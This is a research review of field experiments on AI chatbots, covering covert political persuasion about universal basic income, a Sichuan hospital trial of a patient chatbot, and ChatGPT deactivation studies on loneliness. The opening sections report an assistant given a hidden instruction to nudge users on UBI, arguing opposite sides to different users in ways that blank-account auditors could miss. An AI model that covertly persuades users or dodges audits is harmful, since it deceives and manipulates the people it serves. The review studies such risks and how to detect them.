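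Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion even if users don't, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. An auditor could send the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers. Detection would be easiest if a company pushed all users in the same direction. The chatbot in this experiment argued for UBI with some users and against it with others, so an auditor who used blank accounts or averaged over many users might have missed the pattern. Auditors would need test accounts with known political views, and would have to ask enough questions about work and money to give the chatbot opportunities to persuade.

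### Laboratory and field results before chatbots

Researchers have argued for decades about why persuasion looks stronger in experiments than outside them. The psychologist Carl Hovland wrote about this discrepancy in 1959, when experiments tended to find large changes in attitude and surveys of the public tended to find small ones. One explanation is that everyone in an experiment is shown the message, while people outside it can ignore it.

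Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, tested this with two American government announcements, including a 2007 warning about the finances of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. When the researchers presented the key facts in a survey experiment, people learned them and changed some of their opinions. The actual announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. They did affect people likely to have seen the news coverage, but these effects were smaller than in the survey experiments and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. As with covert persuasion, low exposure explained only part of the gap. But the researchers did not randomly assign who saw the coverage, and people who follow the news differ from those who don't.

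Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, improved on this by randomizing the setting. They assigned half of 12,000 registered voters in and around Tallahassee, Florida, to a field experiment, in which a random half of the households received a free Sunday newspaper for a month. They invited the other 6,000 to a university laboratory, where a random half of those who came read the main political stories from the same newspapers. Everyone answered the same questions at about the same time. Effects were significantly larger in the laboratory, although the gap seemed to narrow when the time between reading and answering was similar.

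The Florida experiment changed the setting but kept the message the same, whereas Velez and colleagues changed both. Their overt chatbot argued at length in a survey, while their covert one made brief remarks during everyday use, so the tenfold gap between them combines the effects of setting and message. Researchers could separate these effects by having the everyday assistant argue as hard as the survey chatbot whenever a user brings up the subject.

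### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate" the persuasive risk AI poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into an overt argument. Their conclusion is right if someone treats the 21-point shift after an assigned conversation as a forecast for all of a chatbot's users, although the shift was never meant to estimate that.

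How much a survey result overstates the wider effect depends on who is doing the persuading. A political campaign has no existing users, so it must first get people to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues ran adverts on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for chatting with their bot. Of 8,253 people who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that when a campaign used a chatbot to text voters in 2026, only 1.7% replied. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the overt one about UBI, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been under 0.4 percentage points.

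The estimated effect of covert persuasion was 1 point, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but a company that runs a popular chatbot could apply the instruction to all its users at almost no cost. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, says a realistic estimate of the effect of political advertising on vote choices is less than one percentage point. A weak message can have as large a total effect as a strong one if it reaches many more people, so "little" in the study's title should not be read as "negligible". Velez and colleagues themselves note that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

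Assumptions about the gap between survey and field can even reverse a comparison. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. They assumed that chatbots would be as persuasive outside a survey as in one, but that adverts would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median expert expected 14%, which would reduce the cost of adverts to about $7 per persuaded voter. Since then, models have become better at the second of Zaller's steps. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models are more persuasive than campaign adverts once people are exposed to the messages. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention remains the harder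 part.

Several features of the field experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Voters' views on UBI are likely easier to change than their views on abortion or a presidential candidate. Such subjects also come up less often. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, and Anthropic found a similarly small share among Claude users. The payments kept participants talking to the assistant when they might otherwise have stopped.

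The researchers also changed the platform partway through. They had planned for nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They therefore added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and, a week later, suggestions for conversations about money and the economy to its home page. Within three weeks, the share had risen to 60%. At the earlier pace, this would have taken 11 more weeks. All three groups saw the new features, so the comparison between them remains fair. But much of the exposure now came shortly before the final survey, leaving any effect less time to fade. The result therefore applies to a chatbot whose owner also steers users toward subjects that suit its aims, as a real company could.

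Other features point the other way. The hidden instruction was deliberately cautious. Participants each had about 18 conversations in which UBI might have come up, by a broad definition, and in the covert group the chatbot raised it in only 11% of them. That was partly because of the instruction, though many of the other conversations may have been poor opportunities to raise UBI. A company willing to risk more complaints could have had its chatbot raise UBI more often or argue for longer.

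Survey experiments might also understate how persuasive a familiar chatbot can be. People may believe an assistant that has helped them for years more readily than an unfamiliar one in a survey, and it may remember what matters to them. Four weeks is a short time to build such trust. Covert persuasion had a somewhat larger effect on participants who trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 SD) than on those who did not (0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about repetition, since more than half of the covert group had at most one conversation that argued the assigned side.

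A determined company would have better tools than a paragraph of instructions. It could train a model to persuade. Simon notes that in the British experiments on 707 issues, such training increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model did. The company could also have the chatbot search the web for sources that favor one side, to make each answer look well supported. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also counts building relationships and directing people's attention as forms of persuasion. An assistant that influenced which problems its users thought about could affect their politics without arguing for a policy, and three questions about UBI would not detect this effect.

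## Patients offered a chatbot before a hospital visit

*Directional AI Advice*, by Yuyu Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared chatbots with campaign adverts), used hospital records of doctors' decisions to measure what happens when patients can consult a chatbot before they see a doctor. Hospitals routinely record these decisions, so the team did not have to rely on asking people what they thought, as researchers did when testing eight weeks of covert persuasion. The preregistered trial ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, and covered 17,676 completed outpatient visits.

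Patients at this hospital book directly with a specialist and have no family doctor to ask first. A consultation lasts about nine minutes. Some patients who booked online received a personal link to a chatbot, usually about a day before the visit, and a message encouraging them to use it. The chatbot, which a startup had built on a general-purpose language model, invited patients to describe their symptoms, gave them medical information, and reminded them that it did not replace a doctor.

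### Randomizing physicians, then patients

The researchers first randomly assigned 117 of the 179 physicians to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. Then, each time a patient booked an exposed physician online, they randomized whether the patient got the link. Patients of unexposed physicians never got it.

| Group | Physician | Chatbot link | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
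| Treatment | Exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | Exposed | No | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | No | 6,010 |

The second layer gives the direct effect of the offer, because treatment and control patients saw the same physicians. The first layer makes it possible to look for spillovers. Neither control nor unexposed patients had the link, so any systematic difference between them must come from their physicians' contact with patients who did:

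direct effect = treatment − control

spillover = control − unexposed

Suppose that seeing patients who had used a chatbot made physicians more reluctant to prescribe to anyone. Physicians might then prescribe at 84% of treatment visits, 86% of control visits and 89% of unexposed visits. The direct effect would be −2 percentage points (84 − 86) and the spillover −3 (86 − 89). A trial that randomized only patients would detect the direct effect but miss the spillover.

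Spillovers, the effects of a treatment on people who did not receive it directly, can be large. In *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference*, Basse and Feller (2016) reanalyzed a Philadelphia trial in which parents received letters about one child's absences from school. Attendance also rose among siblings the letters did not mention, by 60% to 80% as much as it did for the child in the letter. Counting the siblings' gains cut the cost of an extra day of attendance from about $5 to about $3.

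The method assumes that spillovers stay within a cluster, which was a household in Philadelphia and a single physician's patients in Sichuan. If exposed physicians had passed new habits to unexposed colleagues, the comparison would understate the spillover. Chen and colleagues consider this unlikely because physicians work in separate rooms and unexposed physicians' prescribing stayed stable.

### Decisions taken from hospital records

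*Routinely collected data for randomized trials* (Mc Cord, Al-Shahi Salman and colleagues, 2018) points out that the people who enter routine health data usually have no part in the study that uses the data. They therefore have little reason to slant the results. The Sichuan physicians did not know that an experiment was under way. Records also cover people who would never return a questionnaire. The Sichuan study lost data only from the 6.6% of appointments that patients missed, and attendance was similar in all three groups.

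Records have gaps too. In *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data alone*, Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues (2024) followed up people whose mothers had joined a trial of steroids in pregnancy 50 years earlier. In the placebo group, 58 people reported high blood pressure and official records showed it for 38, but only 25 appeared in both sources. A prescription is easier to capture than an illness because the record entry is itself the decision to prescribe. But one hospital's records don't show medicines that patients bought elsewhere, visits to other hospitals, or whether patients needed the drugs they were prescribed.

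### Cautions about medicines, recommendations for tests

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the chatbot's replies in 956 conversations by whether they recommended a treatment or test and whether they raised a caution about it. The last three columns of the table are percentages of the replies that mentioned each topic. The rest of those replies neither recommended the treatment or test nor raised a caution about it.

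| Topic | Replies that mentioned it | Recommended, no caution | Recommended with a caution | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 58% | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| General medicines | 59% | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% |
| Antibiotics | 18% | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% |

The chatbot usually brought these subjects up itself. Patients mentioned general medicines in 11% of their messages and tests in 9%.

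The chatbot recommended general medicines in 63% of the replies that mentioned them, mostly with a caution. Some cautions were against taking drugs without a doctor, such as "Self-use of antibiotics is not recommended", so a patient who follows them may still expect the doctor to prescribe drugs. The rules for classifying replies slightly inflated the number that recommended tests, because they included replies that only listed tests and their purposes.

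Other products follow a similar pattern. When the researchers sent patients' opening messages to six well-known models, each model recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of its mentions of them. For medicines, the share ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues take this spread as a sign that the caution reflects developers' choices, including fear of lawsuits, and not just medical evidence. One stated aim of OpenAI's published guidelines is to protect the company from legal harm. But models also differ in their training data, and the trial did not test whether developers' motives caused the differences in caution.

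### What physicians prescribed and ordered

Offering patients a chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points (confidence interval about 3.4 to 5.8). It raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points (1.1 to 4.3).

| Outcome | Average, treatment and control | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
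| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7 points |

The fall in return visits is the weakest of these results. It was only marginally significant, and not even marginally significant when the analysis allowed for similarities among patients of the same physician. Total spending did not change detectably, but the estimate is compatible with a rise or fall of about 7%.

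The same person could visit twice and get the link only once, so some control patients may have remembered advice from an earlier chat. Counting only each patient's first visit during the trial avoids this problem. In that analysis, prescriptions fell by 3.7 points and testing rose by 3.6, but the effect on antibiotics was no longer significant.

### From the offer to the people who used it

Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 treatment visits, or 17%. Nobody in the control group could open it, so the complier effect on prescriptions is

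−4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ −27 points

This figure describes patients who used this chatbot because the hospital sent them a link. They were younger than the patients who ignored the link, and more likely to be male, employed and on a first visit, so the figure can't be used to predict results for the other 83%.

The effect is also surprisingly large, given that the conversations mostly consisted of one message and one reply. If users would otherwise have received traditional Chinese medicine as often as everyone else, the estimate in the table implies a drop from 18% to 5%.

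The chatbot may not have caused all of the effect. According to the trial's preregistration, Chen's *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (2025), patients who got the link were also prompted to learn about their condition and prepare for the visit. If that prompt alone lowered prescribing by 1 point across the whole treatment group, the chatbot's effect on the patients who used it would be about 21 points instead of 27. The combined effect of the link and the prompt would still be 4.6 points.

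Control patients may also have used other chatbots, in which case the trial measured only what the hospital's chatbot added. Unexposed physicians guessed that 16% of their patients had consulted AI, though such guesses are unreliable. Use of other chatbots would be a bigger problem if the trial were repeated now. In an August 2026 survey of 1,333 people in China, 92% had asked AI about an illness or for medical advice, according to *先问AI再看医生* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报. The hospital's patients, 44% of them farmers, probably used AI much less in mid-2025.

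### Whether the effects spread or lasted

Control patients and unexposed patients received prescriptions and tests at statistically indistinguishable rates, so the trial showed no sign of a spillover. From the second week, exposed physicians as a group wrote fewer prescriptions and ordered more tests than unexposed physicians, but the difference disappeared as soon as patients stopped receiving links.

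These null results apply to physicians who rarely saw a chatbot user. The 998 visits averaged eight or nine per exposed physician in a month, under 9% of visits booked online. Walk-in patients, whom the trial excluded, make up about a third of all visits, so the share of all visits was nearer 6%. Physicians have little reason to change their habits when they hear about a chatbot twice a week, but they might if half their patients mentioned it. Basse and Feller note that the overall effect in a two-stage experiment depends on how many people in each cluster get the treatment. With only 179 physicians, the trial could also have missed a small spillover.

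Patients' behavior may have changed for longer. Between October and December 2025, long after the links had expired, visits by people from the treatment group were 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though their prescriptions were back to normal. The difference in testing was only marginally significant and may be due to chance. If it is real, these patients may have started using other AI tools or learned to ask for tests.

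### Less willing to comply, at least on paper

In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of treatment patients said they intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with 90% of control patients. Treatment patients were also slightly less satisfied and found communication less smooth, though the difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant after adjustment.

Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the rate was lower in the treatment group (11.0%) than in the control group (13.5%). If the treatment group had responded at the control group's rate, and all the extra respondents had said they would comply fully, the gap would have shrunk from 5.5 points to 2.6. The hospital's records are also less worrying than the survey, since both groups bought the medicines and completed the tests at similar rates after physicians ordered them. The records can't show whether patients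 took the medicine at home.

Of the 179 physicians, 171 completed a separate survey. Those in the exposed group more often said that patients described symptoms very clearly (24.8% compared with 19.4%) and less often said that patients were very compliant. With so few physicians, though, a gap of five points amounts to about six people. Eight or nine chatbot users in a month would also probably not have much effect on a physician's overall impression of patients.

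### Why the cautions may not explain the prescriptions

Chen and colleagues argue that patients brought the chatbot's advice to their consultations. The chatbot tended to caution against medicines and recommend tests, and physicians then prescribed less and ordered more tests. Random assignment supports the claim that offering the chatbot changed physicians' decisions. It does not show that the cautions caused the change, because no patient got a version of the chatbot without them.

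Other parts of the package could have produced the same pattern. A patient who has already put their symptoms into words may give the physician better reason to order a specific test and less reason to prescribe a drug just in case. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of how patients use language models over time, participants often consulted the models before appointments to analyze their condition, identify warning signs and compare treatments. A physician might also order tests defensively when a patient seems ready to argue. Of the Sichuan chatbot users surveyed, 81% said they had told the physician about it.

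The preregistration listed prescriptions and tests as outcomes without a predicted direction for either, so their match with the chatbot's advice does not confirm a prediction made in advance. It also listed the length of visits and the physicians' detailed notes, which the paper does not report. Both might have helped to show what changed in the consultation.

Differences between physicians give the argument some support. Among those who considered patients' outside knowledge very helpful, prescribing fell by about 10 points and testing rose by about 9. Among the rest, prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing barely changed. This suggests that something patients said made a difference. It also counts against defensive testing as an explanation, since that should be more common among physicians who dislike being questioned. But a clear description of symptoms would also have more influence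 on a physician who listens. And the researchers asked about these attitudes only after the trial, when physicians in the chatbot group had already seen patients who were offered one.

Specific cautions about traditional Chinese medicine are unlikely to explain the whole estimated fall in its prescriptions. About 131 replies mentioned it, so at most 14% of the 956 conversations could have included a caution about it. Yet the estimated fall among users is 13 percentage points. Cautions could account for all of that only if nearly every one prevented a prescription, even though fewer than one in five patients normally gets such a prescription. The true fall may be as small as 5 points, and general warnings about drugs may also have put people off herbal remedies. Still, the prompt to prepare or the effort of describing symptoms could explain a substantial part of the fall.

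Comparing users who received a caution with users who did not would not isolate the caution's effect, because people with different complaints get different replies. Researchers would have to randomize the advice, for example by giving some patients a version of the chatbot that helps them prepare but does not discuss treatment. They would need a separate test to measure effects on physicians. Burtch (2026), in *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, registered a field experiment on how physicians respond when patients share diagnostic suggestions during online consultations.

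### What a health regulator can use

A regulator deciding whether hospitals like this one should send patients such a link can use the effect of the offer directly, since it already reflects low take-up. Per 1,000 visits, the regulator should expect about 46 fewer that end in a prescription and 27 more with a test. This forecast is less reliable for a hospital where far fewer than 87% of visits end in a prescription, or where a family doctor sees patients first.

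The effect also depends on the chatbot. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), simulated patients consulted ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, 384 times. It recommended unnecessary tests in 91.9% of these consultations and unnecessary medicines in 57.8%. A hospital that offered its patients a similar chatbot might see prescriptions rise.

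The trial is of limited use for making rules about the cautions themselves. In *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？*, a Chinese news report on patients who bring AI diagnoses to their doctors, a lawyer says China has no specific law on liability for AI diagnosis and treatment (吕, 林 and 陈, 2026). If lawmakers write one, developers may make their chatbots more or less cautious, and researchers can't use the trial to predict what physicians would then prescribe. The trial also doesn't measure the harm that cautions are meant to prevent. The same report describes a man in his thirties who typed his symptoms into an AI tool, bought medicine based on its answer, and ended up needing hospital treatment for a liver problem. The trial's data would not include medicines bought that way.

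It is also unknown whether the Sichuan patients were better off. Physicians in China prescribe antibiotics too readily, so the drop in prescriptions probably spared some patients unnecessary drugs, but it may have left others without treatment for infections that needed it. An extra test can find a disease early or waste a patient's money. Fewer patients came back within two weeks, perhaps because more of them had recovered, gone to another hospital or lost confidence in this one. To find out, independent physicians who didn't know which patients had the link would have to judge whether each prescription and test was justified, and researchers would have to track patients' health wherever they next sought care.

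## Taking AI assistants away from regular users

The Sichuan researchers could still find many patients who probably had little experience of AI, but such people are becoming harder to find. Around a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults use AI every day, according to surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Researchers can instead take chatbots away from regular users and pay them for the inconvenience.

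### Control groups that already use chatbots

Suppose a month of chatbot use raises loneliness by 0.20 SD, and 90% of a trial's treatment group use the chatbot they receive. If nobody in the control group uses one, the groups will differ by 0.18 SD. If 60% of the control group use a chatbot of their own,

measured difference = (use in treatment − use in control) × effect of use = (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.20 = 0.06 SD

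The effect on users is the same, but the difference between the groups is a third as large, so a study needs about nine times as many people to detect it. Dividing that difference by the rise in use gives 0.20 again, but this estimate applies only to people who use a chatbot only if a researcher gives them one. As chatbots spread, those people become fewer and more unusual.

Many trials let the control group use AI as usual. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), researchers encouraged 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes, while 60 others used the internet and AI as before. A much larger trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* by Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), had 12,365 French participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The researchers asked half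 of them to have at least one personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days. These people became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. The trial measured the effect of adding personal conversations to people's existing AI use, so it doesn't show how they would have felt with no AI at all.

Akbulut and colleagues checked whether outside use had affected their trial. In the trial, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, one had access to their earlier conversations, and one had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in. After the first session, people with either personalized version were less inclined to act on its advice than people with the version that had no information, by 0.34 and 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. The version with access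 to earlier conversations had none to use yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions may explain the difference.

The researchers then repeated their analyses, adjusting for how often each person used AI outside the study. Four of 71 estimates crossed one of the usual thresholds of statistical significance, and no difference between versions crossed the 5% threshold in either direction.

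Finding similar results after adjusting for outside AI use is reassuring about chance differences between the groups, but the adjustment can't restore differences that outside use has shrunk. Random assignment spreads regular ChatGPT users roughly evenly across the chatbot versions, so adjusting for them should leave the differences about the same, whether or not outside use has shrunk them. A more informative test would be whether the versions differed more among people who rarely used AI elsewhere. Participants also reported their outside use at the start, so the adjustment misses anyone who began asking ChatGPT about the same relationship during the study.

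### Paying people to stop

Deactivation experiments became well known through research on Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a random group of users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time with friends and family and reported higher well-being. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarized.

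Zhao and colleagues applied the method to ChatGPT between May and July 2026. Recruits had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for fourteen days and 319 to give it up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

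Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of these ChatGPT users, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant that people use mainly for tasks like recipes and work emails, rather than for company, affects their social lives.

The control group stops for one day to make the two groups' experiences more alike. If it had not stopped at all, only the treatment group would have faced the blocker, and people who hated it would have dropped out of that group alone. Participants asked to stop would also have found it easier to guess what the researchers hoped to see. With a one-day control, everyone agrees to stop and does so at least briefly. The comparison then measures the effect of fourteen days off relative to one, so any lasting effect of a single day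 off is subtracted from the result. The one-day group still knew that it had been given the easier task.

### Lonelier with the assistant than without it

| Outcome | Fourteen days off compared with one | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD | No |
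| Time spent socializing, from daily surveys | +0.13 SD | No |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 SD | No |

A fall of 0.10 SD would take someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero. Emotional state and general well-being did not change detectably. Zhao and colleagues had planned their sample to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement. A later experiment with about 36,000 participants linked a break from Facebook and Instagram to better emotional well-being, according to Roya News' *36,000 people take part in study on social media break experiment* (2026).

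One possible reason people became less lonely after giving up a work tool is that they went back to asking each other for help. In written answers at the end of the two weeks, 7.7% of the treatment group's responses described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. If that was the main reason, blocking a video site might have had the same effect.

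These answers suggest explanations but don't test them. They come only from people who had stopped for two weeks, and in 42.3% of the responses, people reported little or no change in their social lives. A statistical analysis linked the fall in loneliness to more time socializing and greater satisfaction with it a week earlier. But the researchers did not randomize how much people socialized, so people whose mood was already improving may have socialized more because of it.

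Demand effects are also a concern because participants knew they had given up ChatGPT for two weeks. De Quidt and colleagues' average bound on such effects, 0.13 SD, is larger than the fall in loneliness. However, if participants were trying to please the researchers, they should also have reported better moods, and they did not. The follow-up two weeks later gives more reason for caution about self-reports. The treatment group reported spending much less time using AI than the control group (0.43 SD less). Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was only 0.11 SD and not statistically significant. The records cover a smaller group and a single product, so some of the reported reduction may still be real.

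### Who agreed and who finished

The experiment covers only people who would stop using AI for $40 a week. Someone who runs a business with ChatGPT, or talks to it every night for comfort, might refuse $400. Stopping could help or harm that person more than it did the participants, but the experiment provides no evidence about this. Offering a range of payments would at least show whether the effects differ between people who accept a small payment and people who demand more.

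Uneven dropout could bias the comparison between the two groups. In the treatment group, 263 of 306 people (85.9%) completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3%) in the control group. The bonuses may explain the gap, since the treatment group could earn $80 for complying and the control group only $5.71. Whatever the reason, the treatment group's answers include some from the kind of people who dropped out of the control group.

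Lee (2005), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to measure how much missing outcomes could distort a comparison. He was studying Job Corps, an American training program that could affect both people's wages and whether they had a job. Researchers can observe wages only for people in work, so comparing those wages could mislead in the same way as comparing only the people who finish a survey.

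The method assumes that assignment to the treatment group could make people more likely to finish but never less. The treatment group's finishers then consist of people who would have finished in either group, plus some who finished only because they were in the treatment group. The second kind make up

(85.9 − 74.3) ÷ 85.9 = 13.5%

of the finishers, or about 36 of the 263. Nobody knows which 36, so the method considers the two most extreme possibilities. First, it removes the 13.5% whose loneliness fell the most and compares the rest with the control group, which gives the least favorable estimate. Then it puts them back, removes the 13.5% whose loneliness fell the least or rose the most, and compares again, which gives the most favorable one. The true effect on people who would have finished either way should lie between the two estimates, apart from sampling error.

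The result depends on how much the change in loneliness over the two weeks varied from person to person. If the changes follow a bell curve, removing the 13.5% of people at one end shifts the average of the rest by a quarter of the changes' standard deviation. The table applies this to a fall in loneliness of 0.10 SD. All figures are in standard deviations of loneliness at the start, and the spreads of the changes are assumptions.

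| Assumed spread of individual changes | Most favorable estimate | Least favorable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 SD | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 SD | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| 1.0 SD | −0.35 | +0.15 |

The range includes zero unless most people's loneliness barely changed, so the completed surveys alone can't establish that stopping reduced loneliness. The least favorable estimate is also very pessimistic, because it assumes that the 36 extra finishers were exactly the people who improved the most. Zhao and colleagues instead assumed that people who left resembled those who stayed, after accounting for what was known about them. Giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave produced estimates of similar size. The approach is reasonable, but it would fail if people left because of life changes that no survey recorded.

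Lee's method assumes that assignment affects completion in only one direction, which *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes* identifies as the key assumption. Two weeks without AI may have driven away some people who would have completed one day, which would violate it. More than 13.5% of the treatment group's finishers would then have no counterpart in the control group, and the true range would be wider.

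Researchers can reduce uneven dropout by paying both groups similar amounts for finishing. They can also commit, before seeing any results, to calculating the range. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), written for the French trial, includes Lee's method as a check, although the trial's pilot with 1,000 people found no difference in dropout between the groups.

### Slips, relief and withdrawal

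Among those who finished, 81.4% of the treatment group stayed off AI assistants for the full fourteen days, and 91.6% of the control group stayed off for their one day. If people who slipped got no benefit, the effect on those who complied would be 0.10 ÷ 0.814, or about 0.12 SD. This estimate is probably too high, because someone who sent one message on day thirteen counts as having broken the rules but still had nearly two weeks off.

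Undetected AI use would bias the results in the opposite direction. The researchers could see messages sent to ChatGPT from any device, but they relied on participants to report using other assistants on their phones, even though admitting it could lose them $80. Blocking chatbots also doesn't remove AI from search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found that Google's AI summaries appeared for about 42% of their participants' searches. The experiment on ChatGPT users is therefore better understood as a large cut in AI use than as two weeks without AI.

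The first days of a break may also differ from later ones. A person who has forgotten how to start a cover letter may be irritable at first and fine by the end of the week, while another may enjoy the novelty and then get bored. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten frequent users through a temporary withdrawal in a four-day diary study. Diaries can capture such reactions in detail, but four days is too short to show whether they pass. In the two-week experiment, the gap between the groups in daily social contact widened over time. This is evidence against an initial relief that soon wore off, though two weeks is still too short to show where the trend would end.

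Some effects appeared only after people got their assistants back. At the follow-up, the treatment group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, by 0.18 SD each. Neither difference had been significant while the treatment group was abstaining. Zhao and colleagues suggest these effects may take longer to develop. People may also have been proud of having coped, or glad to have ChatGPT again.

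### Stopping is not starting in reverse

The fall of 0.10 SD is an effect of stopping, measured by comparing established users with how they would have been had they carried on. The effect of starting compares a new user with the same person had they never begun, so the fall doesn't prove that ChatGPT had made these users 0.10 SD lonelier in the first place. By the time they stop, established users may have lost the habit of asking a colleague for help, and the colleague may have stopped offering it. Two weeks may not be long enough to rebuild that.

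At the follow-up, when the treatment group was free to use AI again, it was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 SD. If loneliness depended only on current AI use, this gap should have closed. The break may have revived friendships that lasted after it ended, or reduced people's AI use for longer than the ChatGPT records could show. In the treatment group, 76% completed the follow-up, compared with 66% in the control group, so this larger estimate is no more reliable than the first one.

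Participants with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from stopping, which would make sense if long use gradually changes people's habits. But account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters differ from latecomers in many other ways.

Trials in which people start using a chatbot have had mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. The French trial found that daily personal conversations made people lonelier. That is consistent with the finding that ChatGPT users became less lonely when they stopped. But the French participants were told to talk about their feelings, while the ChatGPT users mostly gave up help with tasks, so neither estimate can be used to check the size of the other.

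How useful these results are depends on the decision. A school considering chatbots for pupils who have never used them needs a trial that introduces them to new users. An employer considering AI-free weeks for staff who use ChatGPT every day would learn more from a deactivation experiment. But participants in the experiment stopped while their friends and colleagues carried on, and the effects might differ if a whole office stopped at once. Colleagues might have more time to answer each other's questions, or they might be too busy.

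### Assigned kinds of use, chosen amounts

Fang and colleagues' four-week trial varied how people used a chatbot instead of taking it away. It randomly assigned them to text or voice and to a type of conversation, and loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. This is causal evidence that switching people between these kinds of use has no large average effect on loneliness over four weeks. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether these kinds of use were all harmless or all equally harmful.

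The link between heavier use and loneliness is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial would not fully solve this, because an event during the trial, such as a divorce, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

A comparison that combines the assigned and chosen parts of the trial has a less obvious flaw. MIT Media Lab, summarizing the trial together with a study of ChatGPT logs by OpenAI, reports that voice was associated with better well-being when used briefly but with worse outcomes after prolonged daily use. Suppose voice particularly appeals to lonely people, so that they talk for an hour a day if they get voice but only ten minutes if they get text. The heavy voice users will then be lonelier than the heavy text users even if voice has no effect on loneliness.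 Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, rather than only the heavy users, avoids this problem.

To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomize how much people use AI, for example by capping some users at ten minutes a day. A deactivation experiment is the most extreme version, since it cuts use to zero. It also gives a weak test of whether AI use causes loneliness, after Fang and colleagues found that the two were correlated. If it does, the heaviest users should usually benefit most from stopping. Among the 625 ChatGPT users, the benefit was unrelated to how many minutes a day they had reported using AI. However, self-reported minutes are unreliable, and people willing to stop for $40 a week may not include the heaviest users.

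### Beliefs and political knowledge

No published deactivation experiment on AI appears to have measured political knowledge or other beliefs about the world, even though the Facebook experiment showed that the method can detect effects on both knowledge and polarization. Users who lose access to an AI assistant might miss out on explanations of the news, or they might drop false beliefs that the assistant had been reinforcing.

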